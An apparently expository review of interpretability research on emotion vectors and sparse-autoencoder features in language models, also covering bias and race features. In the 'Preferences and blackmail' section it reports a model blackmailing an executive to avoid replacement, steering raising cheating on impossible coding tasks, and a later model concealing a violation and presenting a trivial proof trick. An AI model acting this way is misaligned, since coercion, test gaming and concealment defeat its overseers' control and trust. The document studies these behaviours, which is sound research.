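To check the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first searched a large collection of other documents for the texts that activated each vector most. These texts illustrated the intended emotion. The tokens each vector promotes mostly fit too. The "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The "desperate" vector promotes "urgent" but also "bankrupt", which suggests that it partly represents financial trouble.

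Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve user messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning. They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including those about a break-in and a colleague who steals credit. They connect this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy, so at this token the vectors partly reflect the coming reply.

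A third test varied only the dose in a message where a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers. A detector of emotional words couldn't produce this result, because the rest of the message stayed the same.

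The strongest texts looked less convincing in an independent replication. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model. This version has not been trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Hollowell checked 300 by hand, and 298 of them clearly depicted the intended emotion.

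Hollowell then searched 47,274 documents for the token that most activated each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so the emotion vectors did better than chance. But most of the strongest passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both. In 148 cases, one of a vector's top documents contained the emotion word itself, but the activation peaked on that word in only 9 of them.

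The passages around these peaks were mostly appropriate, and Hollowell concludes that the vectors reliably find emotional passages but often don't locate the emotion within them. They also distinguish poorly between related emotions, so the 171 words yield far fewer than 171 separate detectors. In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, and those for "frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 strongest passages. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peak on the same token of the same document.

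Hollowell also compared each vector's activation on its own stories with its activation on ordinary text, and found a median gap of 2.08 standard deviations. If activations on ordinary text followed a normal distribution, about 2% of ordinary tokens would exceed a cutoff set at the level of a typical story. That is five times the density of the Neuronpedia feature for grief and loss. For diffuse emotions such as "troubled" and "upset", the gap was below 1.2, and more than 11% of ordinary tokens would exceed the cutoff. Some of these tokens would be emotional, but a user who wants high specificity for single tokens would need a much higher cutoff, which would miss many tokens in the stories.

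### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They compared the results with human ratings from a 1977 study, which covers 45 of the 171 words.

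The first component explained 26% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81. The second explained 15% and correlated with arousal at 0.66. (Hollowell points out that labels on other figures in the paper put the shares at 27% and 14%.) Hollowell's results for Gemma were similar. The last column of the table shows a control that uses only the vectors representing tokens before the first layer, averaged over the same stories, so the model has not yet processed the text.

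| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma, before the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first component | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Its correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance explained by second component | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Its correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Much of the geometry is therefore present in the stories' choice of words. Happy and miserable characters do different things even when the text names no emotion, and the words for these things already differ in valence. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry surprising and treat it as a sanity check. This is reasonable, because the geometry can't show that the model has an abstract concept of each emotion.

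Of the two dimensions, arousal has weaker support. In Claude, it is spread over the second and third components in proportions that vary by layer. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, despite the nearly identical correlation, because it appears as a clear second component only in later layers and with the full list of words. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell also cites two other studies from 2026 in which arousal was hard to recover. In three models, Sun and colleagues found no single component that correlated with it above 0.54, and van der Ben and colleagues found correlations between 0.17 and 0.45, depending on the collection of stories.

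The first two components leave 59% of the variance in Claude's emotion vectors unexplained, so these two scales don't fully describe the vectors. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, but Sofroniew and colleagues found them in different clusters when they sorted the vectors into ten.

### The emotion relevant at each point in a text

A vector for "sad" could track a character's sadness through a whole text, or it could respond wherever sadness matters for what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive all night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to their values at the colon before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The values at the colon predicted those during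 the reply better than the values at the end of the message did (0.87 against 0.59).

The vectors thus switch from encoding the user's emotion to encoding the one that suits the reply. They can also encode a third person's emotion. When a text says that one person is upset and another is calm, and later refers to the calm one as "her", the "calm" vector is active on "her" only in later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as *local* because they encode the emotion relevant to processing the current phrase or predicting the next one.

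Earlier text can still affect these local representations. In another pair of messages, a user says things in their marriage have been really "good" or really "hard", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differs mainly at the word "good" or "hard". In late layers, the difference persists through the description of the party and is pronounced just before the reply.

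The effect of negation depends on the layer in the same way. In early layers, an emotion's vector is about equally active on the emotion word whether or not the user is feeling the emotion. By the late layers, its activation is near zero when the emotion is negated and still strongly positive when it isn't. A reader who tests an early-layer dictionary entry on "I am not sad" might therefore see it fire and conclude that it detects a word. They would probably be right about that layer, but the result is little evidence of how the model represents sadness in later layers. The Neuronpedia feature for grief and loss is in layer 4, so it is worth testing this way.

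In another Tylenol message, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. In late layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, even within the user's message, although nobody in the text is terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation. If so, it is unclear whether the vector stands for terror or for the kind of danger that would terrify someone.

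### Present speaker and other speaker

Since the story vectors don't belong to any one character, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for vectors that do. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and assigned each speaker an emotion independently, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. From these dialogues they built four vectors for each emotion:

| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
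|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For each emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. The model therefore has at least two directions for sadness, one for the sadness of whoever is speaking and one for the listener's. Emotions are related in much the same way in both sets, with similar emotions close together.

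Neither set is specific to humans or assistants. Replacing the two names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced vectors very similar to the originals. The sets depend on who is speaking at the moment, much as Zhang and McCoy's scheme of words and roles depends on a word's position in a sentence.

The story vectors are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker vectors. Someone using only the "sad" story vector could therefore miss sadness in the other speaker. The other-speaker vectors also seem to include how the present speaker might react to the other person's emotion.

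These emotions are standalone in that the same vector works across topics and for any pair of speakers, but they still depend on context because the direction varies with whose emotion it is. A test for standalone features that varies only the topic would miss this dependence.

### A classifier that failed outside its own data

The model might still represent a character's emotion throughout a scene, even when the character is hiding anger while discussing the weather. To look for such a lasting representation, Sofroniew and colleagues generated scenarios that begin with a description of a character's emotion. The character then shows the emotion, hides it or talks about something unrelated. The researchers trained a logistic regression to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using the model's activations on the character's turns. This simple classifier learns a direction for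 each emotion from labelled examples. They tested it on 10% of the data, which they had kept out of training. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Type of scenario | Correct |
|---|---|
| Emotion shown naturally | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Emotion not expressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Emotion not expressed, character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Emotion not expressed, character discusses other people | 82.6% |

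These figures are probably not strong evidence for a lasting representation, even though the lowest is almost six times chance. When the researchers ran the classifier's directions over a large collection of natural documents, the activations were very low, and the passages that activated them most strongly contained little recognisable emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

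This validation has two flaws. The test dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so any quirk that helped the classifier on one also helped it on the other. The test also contained only dialogues with one of the 15 emotions, and the classifier had to pick one each time. The test therefore could not measure how often the classifier detects an emotion where there is none, which is the most common kind of error on ordinary text, where most tokens express no emotion. A classifier could be highly accurate on this test and still have very low specificity on other text.

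It is also odd that the classifier did worse when characters showed their emotion than when they hid it, since open displays should be the easiest case. The opening description may explain this. If it was still in the model's context during the dialogue, attention layers could have carried the emotion forward from it, and the classifier would have measured how well the model retains an instruction.

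A lasting state could still exist despite the negative result. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model may not need one in its activations at every token, because attention can look up an earlier passage when the emotion becomes relevant again. A classifier that reads one token at a time would miss information stored this way, as well as any state that doesn't correspond to a single direction.

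The same scenarios did produce a vector for a "deflected emotion", as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. This vector is closer to a context-bound concept, in which anger appears only together with its concealment.

### Preferences and blackmail

The vectors also affect what the model does. In one experiment, Claude repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Sofroniew and colleagues used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, a chess rating that here rises each time the activity is chosen. They then added an emotion vector, scaled to half the typical length of the residual stream, while the model read half of the activities.

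Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

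The directions for pleasant emotions raised the model's preferences, and those for unpleasant emotions lowered them. This shows that the directions affect the model's preferences, but it is weak evidence that each one represents a distinct emotion, because 35 directions that only measured valence could give much the same result.

A test in which the model could resort to blackmail separates the emotions better. The model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. With vectors added or subtracted at 5% of the typical length of the residual stream, the share of blackmail attempts in one such scenario changed as follows:

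| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain these effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. The experiment used an early version of the model, and Anthropic notes that the released version rarely blackmails. The "desperate" vector also affected how often the model cheated on impossible programming tasks, from about 5% of the time with strong steering away from it to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

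The blackmail results would look the same if the "desperate" vector represented having few options left and little time, without any emotion.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues for this second reading, in which the model mainly represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether its actions are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotion words will pick up part of this structure, and steering with them will often work. The method can't distinguish the two readings because it recovers any direction that correlates with the chosen words.

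Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one test, the model tries to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector rises during honest attempts and drops when it settles on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rise as it presents an incorrect proof. Peiris takes the rise in "satisfied" as a sign that the vectors follow the situation. But people are also pleased with proofs they wrongly believe are correct, so the result also fits the view that the vectors represent someone's emotion. The "terrified" vector's response to a cheerful message about an overdose seems harder to explain as anyone's emotion, though it could still be the emotion the model associates with its reply.

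Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with the desperation vector greatly increased cheating, and that in some transcripts the text showed no visible emotion. Peiris mistakenly bases one argument on nearly the opposite result, that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour.

Even if the vectors do represent emotions, we can't tell from them whether emotions are standalone, because the vectors are averages. Suppose a model had no general direction for sadness, only 100 separate directions of length one, all at right angles to one another, one for each topic in the stories. Their average would have a length of 0.1. Scaled to length one, it would register at 0.1 on a sad story about any of the topics, while the topic's own direction would register at 1. The average would therefore look like a weak but general sadness vector, even though the model had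 no general direction for sadness.

Such a vector would fail in situations outside the 100 topics, because each new situation would have its own unrelated direction. The vectors for Claude passed several tests in such situations, including an overdose, a dead pet and blackmail, so the model probably has something that many instances of an emotion share.

This still doesn't show what a dictionary for the same model would contain, since the sparsity penalty can hide a general direction inside combined features. Emotion vectors can mislead in the opposite way, because starting with 171 emotion words produces 171 vectors whether or not the model divides up emotions that way. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that the same method would produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status among a model's concepts.

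Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors against SAE features, which researchers find without choosing words in advance. In some of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model concealed a violation. The published analysis of these episodes reports active SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion but gives no results for emotion vectors. If the vectors were inactive there, they would be missing something important about the model's state. In an existing comparison, an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with each of the ten nearest emotion vectors, all of which are for unpleasant, intense emotions.

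## Emotion features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

An autoencoder isn't given a list of emotions, so its dictionary could contain one feature for fear, a dozen for different frightening situations, or none. Researchers have to decide which features count as emotion features, and four studies from 2025 and 2026 each did this differently.

### Features that change the model's answer

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, looked for the features that models use when they name an emotion. They studied seven open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, using public dictionaries for every layer. Their 9,870 short texts describe experiences that the writers had labelled as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. Each text was followed by "the emotion implied is:", and the model's answer was whichever of the six words had the highest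 logit.

They then narrowed down the features in four steps:

1. They recorded which features were active on the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and dropped those active on fewer than 1% of the texts. For each emotion, they kept the features whose average activation on its texts was in the top 10%.
2. They set each remaining feature to zero and measured how much this changed the logit of the emotion word.
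3. They kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions.
4. They ranked these by effect, removed them in groups of up to 30, and kept the smallest group beyond which the effect stopped growing.

The first step alone would let through a feature that responds to the end of the prompt, since it would be strongly active for all six emotions. The third step is meant to remove such features. It uses *normalized entropy*, a measure of how evenly a feature's effects are spread. If removing a feature changes the logit for emotion $e$ by $w_e$, then

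$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'}|w_{e'}|}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_e \ln p_e.$$

Here $p_e$ is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on emotion $e$. Suppose removing one feature changes the logit for "fear" by 0.8 and leaves the other five logits unchanged. Its share for fear is 1, and its entropy is 0. Suppose removing another feature changes the logits for "anger", "disgust", "fear" and "sadness" by 0.2 each. Each share is ¼, and the entropy is ln 4 / ln 6, or 0.77. The two features have the same total effect, but only the first is selective. A feature that affects all six words equally has an entropy of 1.

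Shu and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the entropy values and kept the features that more probably belonged to the lower one, rather than setting a fixed cutoff. This procedure produces two groups even if the values form a continuum, so whether a feature counts as selective depends partly on the other features in the comparison.

The formula also ignores the direction of an effect. A feature that raises "disgust" by 0.3 and lowers "anger" by 0.3 has an entropy of 0.39, the same as a feature that raises both, although only the first helps the model tell the two emotions apart. More importantly, this entropy measures which words a feature affects, not which texts activate it. A feature could affect only the word "surprise" and still activate on many joyful texts, so low entropy doesn't imply high specificity.

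### Which emotions have few features

The selection left an average of 251 features per model, counting two dictionaries separately where a model had two. Shu and colleagues report this as 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. That figure must exclude layers with no selected features. In Llama 3.1, for example, the 155 selected features would average less than one per layer for each emotion if spread over all 32 layers. The features typically first appear around the middle of a model, and their effects grow towards the last layers.

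The table shows averages for each emotion. The last column gives the F1 score of the models' answers, which combines specificity and sensitivity.

| Emotion | Selective features | Average effect of one feature on the emotion's logit | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
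| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Fear and surprise depend on a few strong features, and disgust on many weak ones. Shu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why models recognise some emotions less accurately than others. The explanation fits disgust but not surprise, which has the lowest score despite its strong features. Sadness also has many weak features, yet models recognise it well. So the number and strength of an emotion's features don't predict how often models get it wrong.

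Overlap between emotions explains the errors better. Some features were selected for more than one emotion, which is why the six counts add up to about 291 rather than 251. Disgust and anger share the most, about 12% of their combined features. Their features also tend to be active on the same texts (a correlation of 0.48), as do those for surprise and joy (0.30). When the researchers copied the activations of disgust features into the models' processing of texts about other emotions, the models often switched to "anger" instead of "disgust".

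Another experiment shows why low entropy isn't enough. Amplifying the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and left most other emotions unchanged. Amplifying the surprise features made the models worse at recognising nearly every emotion. The surprise features had a selective effect, but they were also weakly active on some texts about other emotions, so amplifying them made "surprise" outrank the correct answer on those texts.

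Some of the overlap may come from the texts. Each text has a single label, but someone who reports disgust at a cruel act may well be angry too, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of token is another complication, because a feature just before the answer may represent the word the model is about to produce rather than the emotion in the text. The effects grow towards the last layers, which would fit this explanation.

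The researchers trained one multiplier for each selected feature to improve the models' answers. To rule out simple word cues, they then removed texts with words or phrases that gave away the label. On the remaining texts, the multipliers still raised the average F1 score from 0.54 to 0.65. This makes it less likely that the features merely detect telltale words, but it doesn't show whether they represent an emotion or the name of one.

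Some evidence also suggests that features can be context-bound. Shu and colleagues grouped texts by which of the selected features each text activated, then read the strongest examples in each group. In some models, joy split into shared or personal experiences, such as a trip to an aquarium, and achievements, such as getting a university place. Disgust split into physical aversion, such as eating a spoiled pistachio, and moral aversion, such as detesting a soldier's cruelty. Sadness didn't separate as cleanly, and most of its groups centred on loss. The grouping method always returns the number of groups requested, so these splits are suggestive at best.

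### Features active on emotion words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, selected features by their activity on single words. They began with 26 emotion words and a database of words that people associate with them. For each emotion, they took up to ten associated words whose SAE features most resembled those of the emotion word, and collected every feature that was active on any of these words. They did this separately in English and Chinese, for a Gemma model and a Llama model.

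In the main Gemma dictionary, this rule selected 8,249 of 16,384 features for English, including 986 for fear alone. A feature that responds to nouns or to the beginning of a text would qualify, so being on the list is almost no evidence that a feature is specific to an emotion.

The researchers then tested whether the features could predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on the words' feature activations. Features selected in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and significantly better than features selected in neither. A model trained on these shared features in one language could also predict ratings in the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

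The features as a group therefore contain information about emotion that carries over between languages. Whether the selected features concentrate this information is less clear. A feature active on at least one of a few hundred words is probably active on many other words too, which makes it more useful for predicting almost anything. A comparison set built the same way from words for tools or furniture would have tested this, but the three sets Wu and colleagues compared don't include one.

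For steering, they used a much shorter list. They found groups of features that were active together on an emotion's words, and kept those that contributed most. This reduced the 986 features for fear to 45. Across six basic emotions, the final lists averaged 40 features in Gemma but only about 4 in Llama. This tenfold difference may come from the models, the layers, the dictionaries or the tuning of the selection, all of which differed. In both models, adding the features' directions moved generated sentences towards the intended emotion, according to a separate classifier.

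### Features that promote emotion words

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, instead searched for emotion features by the tokens they promote. They used one middle layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features. For each emotion, they ranked the features by how strongly each one promotes words for that emotion, such as "anger" and "fury" for anger. A language model then rated how well the top candidates' promoted tokens matched the emotion. Finally, they steered with the best candidates while the model under study wrote a scene, and five language models judged which emotion the scene expressed.

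For Llama, they had earlier picked features by their activity on emotional scenes. The two methods found different features in the same dictionary:

| Emotion | Promoted tokens of the feature found by activity | Promoted tokens of the feature found by promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | wait, waiting, patience | boring, boredom, bored |
| Excitement | festival, concert, music, camping | excitement, excited |
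| Confusion | street, city, sidewalk | clarify, misconception, confusion |

Steering with the street feature produced scenes of people lost in a city, but the judges classified none of them as confusion. Steering with the feature for "clarify" and "misconception" produced confusion in all three test scenes. Using only the first method would suggest that the dictionary represents emotions through situations, while using only the second would suggest that each emotion has its own feature.

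A feature that activates on text about exciting festivals might represent exciting festivals or festivals in general, and only testing it on text about dull festivals would show which. A feature for "excitement" might represent only the word, and stay inactive when a character is excited but nobody says so.

### Modulators and combinations

Presa and de Oliveira also identified features that change how a model expresses an emotion. *Self features* affect the first-person voice it writes in. In Llama, these include features for a lyrical voice, an autobiographical one and one they call "reverent-grateful". *Register modulators* affect style. In each model, one of these makes the model convey emotion through physical detail instead of naming it.

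They also tested combinations by adding several features' directions at once. In Llama, they found no single feature that produced joy under their original test, but adding the excitement and reverent-grateful features together produced it in 15 of 15 judgments (three scenes with five judges each). Alone, the excitement feature produced excitement and the reverent-grateful feature produced a reverent tone. The best combination for adoration used features for romance, reverence and a style of showing instead of telling. Judges found adoration in 12 of 15 cases and joy in 3. Without the style feature, they still found adoration in 12 but joy in 8, so the style feature mainly reduced joy.

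Presa and de Oliveira describe the reverent-grateful feature as a recurring component of some emotions, not a universal one. They paired it with sadness, horror, fear, awe and anger, which a general modifier should change in a similar way. Only fear became clearly more contemplative. Horror and anger stayed raw, and the scenes for sadness and awe were already contemplative without the feature.

Whether producing an emotion requires combining features also depends on the model and the judging method. In Gemma, a single feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgments, and combinations like those used for Llama failed, usually because the added directions were so strong that they made the text incoherent. Even in Llama, single features could produce joy when the judges had to choose one emotion from a list of 15 instead of answering yes or no. Each result rests on only two to seven generated texts.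 The emotion can also change with steering strength, as with one Llama feature that produced aesthetic appreciation at a strength of 8 and confusion at 14. A randomly chosen feature also scored 6 out of 7 for confusion, because it made the text incoherent.

The combinations show that two directions together are enough to make Llama write joyfully, but Llama may not use both when it reads or writes about joy without steering. Testing this would require checking whether the two features are active together more often on ordinary joyful texts than on texts that are only excited or reverent.

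### The same sentence in a different emotion

In ordinary text, particular emotions tend to occur with particular situations. Descriptions of disgust mention spoiled food more often than descriptions of joy do, so a feature for spoiled food can look like a feature for disgust. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying speech. It examines the text-to-speech system IndexTTS2, which uses a language model to turn text into tokens that describe sound. The system copies the speaker's voice from one recording and the emotional style from another. It can read "The train stopped at the next station" in the same voice but in a neutral, angry, happy or sad tone, so the emotion changes while the content stays the same.

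Du and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on one layer of this language model. They then generated 43,408 utterances, matched by text and speaker across the four tones. For each feature, they counted the utterances in which it was active on at least one token, and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{emotion}} - n_{\text{neutral}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of matched pairs, and $n_{\text{emotion}}$ and $n_{\text{neutral}}$ are the numbers of emotional and neutral versions that activate the feature. Suppose one feature is active in 95 of 100 angry versions and 90 of the neutral ones, and another is active in 40 angry versions and no neutral ones. The first scores 0.05 and the second 0.40. Ranking by activity in angry speech alone would place the first feature higher, even though it mostly responds to something other than anger.

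Most features scored close to zero. For anger, the top six all had the maximum score of 1, so they were active in every angry version and in none of the neutral ones. The top-six lists for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to demonstrating standalone emotion features, since a feature tied to one kind of sentence or one speaker could not reach a score of 1.

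However, the score compares each emotion only with neutral speech. An anger feature could be active in many happy utterances without being among the top six for happiness. It might also follow a property of the sound that often goes with anger. Steering with one of the selected features raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the speech louder. Loudness may be part of what makes speech angry, but the same result would appear if the feature represented only loudness.

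Steering a single feature was enough to make speech steadily happier, while anger and sadness benefited more from steering several. With six selected features per emotion, 20 listeners rated how well the speech expressed the intended emotion at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 1.82 for six random features. This listening test is better evidence that the selected features affect emotion than the automatic measure of emotional similarity. For anger, the automatic measure gave 0.912 for the selected features and 0.892 for random ones, while features chosen by activation strength scored only 0.822.

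Du and colleagues also trained a dictionary with 10,240 features. It reconstructed the activations more accurately but spread each emotion over more features, which were harder to interpret. They kept the smaller dictionary for this reason, so the clear emotion features they report partly result from that choice.

### One feature per emotion or several

The evidence points to a mixture of standalone and context-bound features, and the mixture depends on the dictionary. Shu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. For each of four Gemma 3 models, they used two dictionaries with the same number of features per layer but different sparsity settings, called "small" and "big". They found the following numbers of emotion-selective features:

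| Model | "Small" setting | "Big" setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 134 | 313 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 186 | 322 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 170 | 437 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 161 | 518 |

In the last model, fear had 20 features with an average effect of 2.07 in one dictionary and 103 features with an average effect of 0.20 in the other, where its features were the weakest of all six emotions. Whether fear relies on a few strong features therefore varies by dictionary, even within the same model. The finding that disgust has weak features is more robust, since its features had the lowest average effect in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and dictionary.

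A search of the early layers will find few features that affect the model's answer, even though Wu and colleagues could predict valence ratings from features a quarter of the way through the model.

The method used to select features can determine whether emotions look standalone or context-bound. Measuring effects on six emotion words favours features that help the model choose among those words, whatever the text is about. Searching by promoted tokens favours features for emotion vocabulary. Both methods tend to make emotions look standalone. Ranking features by activity on emotional scenes also selects features for the situations in those scenes, which makes emotions look context-bound. The matched-text design avoids this, but it would also miss a feature for anger at a betrayal, because reading a sentence about a train in an angry voice doesn't involve a betrayal.

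For text, none of the four studies measured how often a single feature is active on the same emotion in unrelated situations. This measurement is also missing for the sadness feature in Llama 3.1. A researcher could make it with matched texts, describing each of many events, such as a school reunion, once with a sad narrator and once with a contented one, without naming either emotion. The share of sad versions that activate the feature would measure its sensitivity to sadness across situations, and the contented versions would show how much of its activity comes from the events themselves.

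## Features for race, gender, bias and persona

Social categories pose the same problem as emotions, because in ordinary text they tend to occur with particular situations. For example, nurses in biographies are mostly women. A feature that fires on these biographies could be standalone, representing women in any setting, or context-bound, representing only women in caring professions. It could also represent an *association*, something that often accompanies the category in text without being part of it, such as hospital wards regardless of who works there.

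### Steering features related to social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested whether steering has predictable effects on standard tests as well as in a few striking conversations. It covers 29 features related to social bias and political views, all from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists their labels, few of which name a social group. Ten concern age, gender and sexuality, disability or discrimination, including "Gender bias awareness" and "Racism, discrimination, offense". Most of the others cover political views, neutrality, balance or agreement, and one covers Asian food. One feature covers Asian ethnicity, countries and culture together, and another covers gender roles, particularly attitudes towards working mothers. The researchers chose which features to include, so a group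 missing from this list may still have a feature in the dictionary.

They steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20. To check whether steering had damaged the model, they tested its general knowledge with MMLU and its biomedical knowledge with PubMedQA. A third test, BBQ, measures nine kinds of social bias with multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Many of its questions give too little information to single anyone out, so the right answer is "can't tell."

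For all 29 features, general knowledge held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that. Within this range, raising the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age bias. (These figures appear to be percentage points, since Anthropic also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease.)

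Political features behaved similarly. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

Turning up the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias, as their labels suggest. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ.

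### What off-target effects leave undecided

Steering adds a feature's direction everywhere, including places where the feature is normally inactive, so an off-target effect doesn't directly measure poor specificity. The gender bias feature might represent stereotypes in general, in which case its label is too narrow. Its direction might overlap with another feature's. Or the feature might be specific to gender bias, while later layers of the model connect gender bias with other prejudices.

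Durmus et al. found evidence of such a connection between views on abortion and immigration. They told the model, without steering it, to adopt a view on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when told to be generally against abortion. This difference is larger than the one from steering, and it can't come from overlapping feature directions. The model has apparently learned that these opinions often go together. The pattern was not entirely regular, because the model gave anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time when told to strongly support abortion rights. Durmus et al. did not make this comparison for gender and age bias, so the cause of that off-target effect is still unknown.

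Turning up the feature labeled "gender bias awareness" won't necessarily reduce bias. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topic of the texts on which a feature fires, not the direction of its effect. In an example from the appendix, the model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with "he" and with "she". With the feature at 5, it wrote only "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. This fits a feature for gender as a topic of discussion better than a feature for fairness. The study didn't measure where the feature fires, so it's unclear whether the feature is standalone or bound to discussions of prejudice.

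### A race feature in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as white or Black. They used public dictionaries of about 16,000 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each summary, they recorded the highest activation of every feature, then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these numbers. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier could seldom rely on an explicit statement.

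In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity. It fires strongly on "Black" and "African-American". The examples that activate it most also include preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Others involve cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

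A reader of the public dictionary could easily miss this behaviour, because the dictionary's examples come from general text. Ahsan and Wallace found several labels that did not fit medical notes at all. For instance, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often fired on mentions of heart valve replacements. "Replacing a part" might describe both uses. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels based on the discharge summaries.

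### Category or association

The race feature may fire on "cocaine" because attention layers carried the patient's race forward from earlier in the note, in which case the feature still tracks race. Or it may fire on the word in anyone's notes, in which case it tracks an association between race and cocaine. Comparing how often it fires on "cocaine" in the notes of Black and white patients would separate the two explanations.

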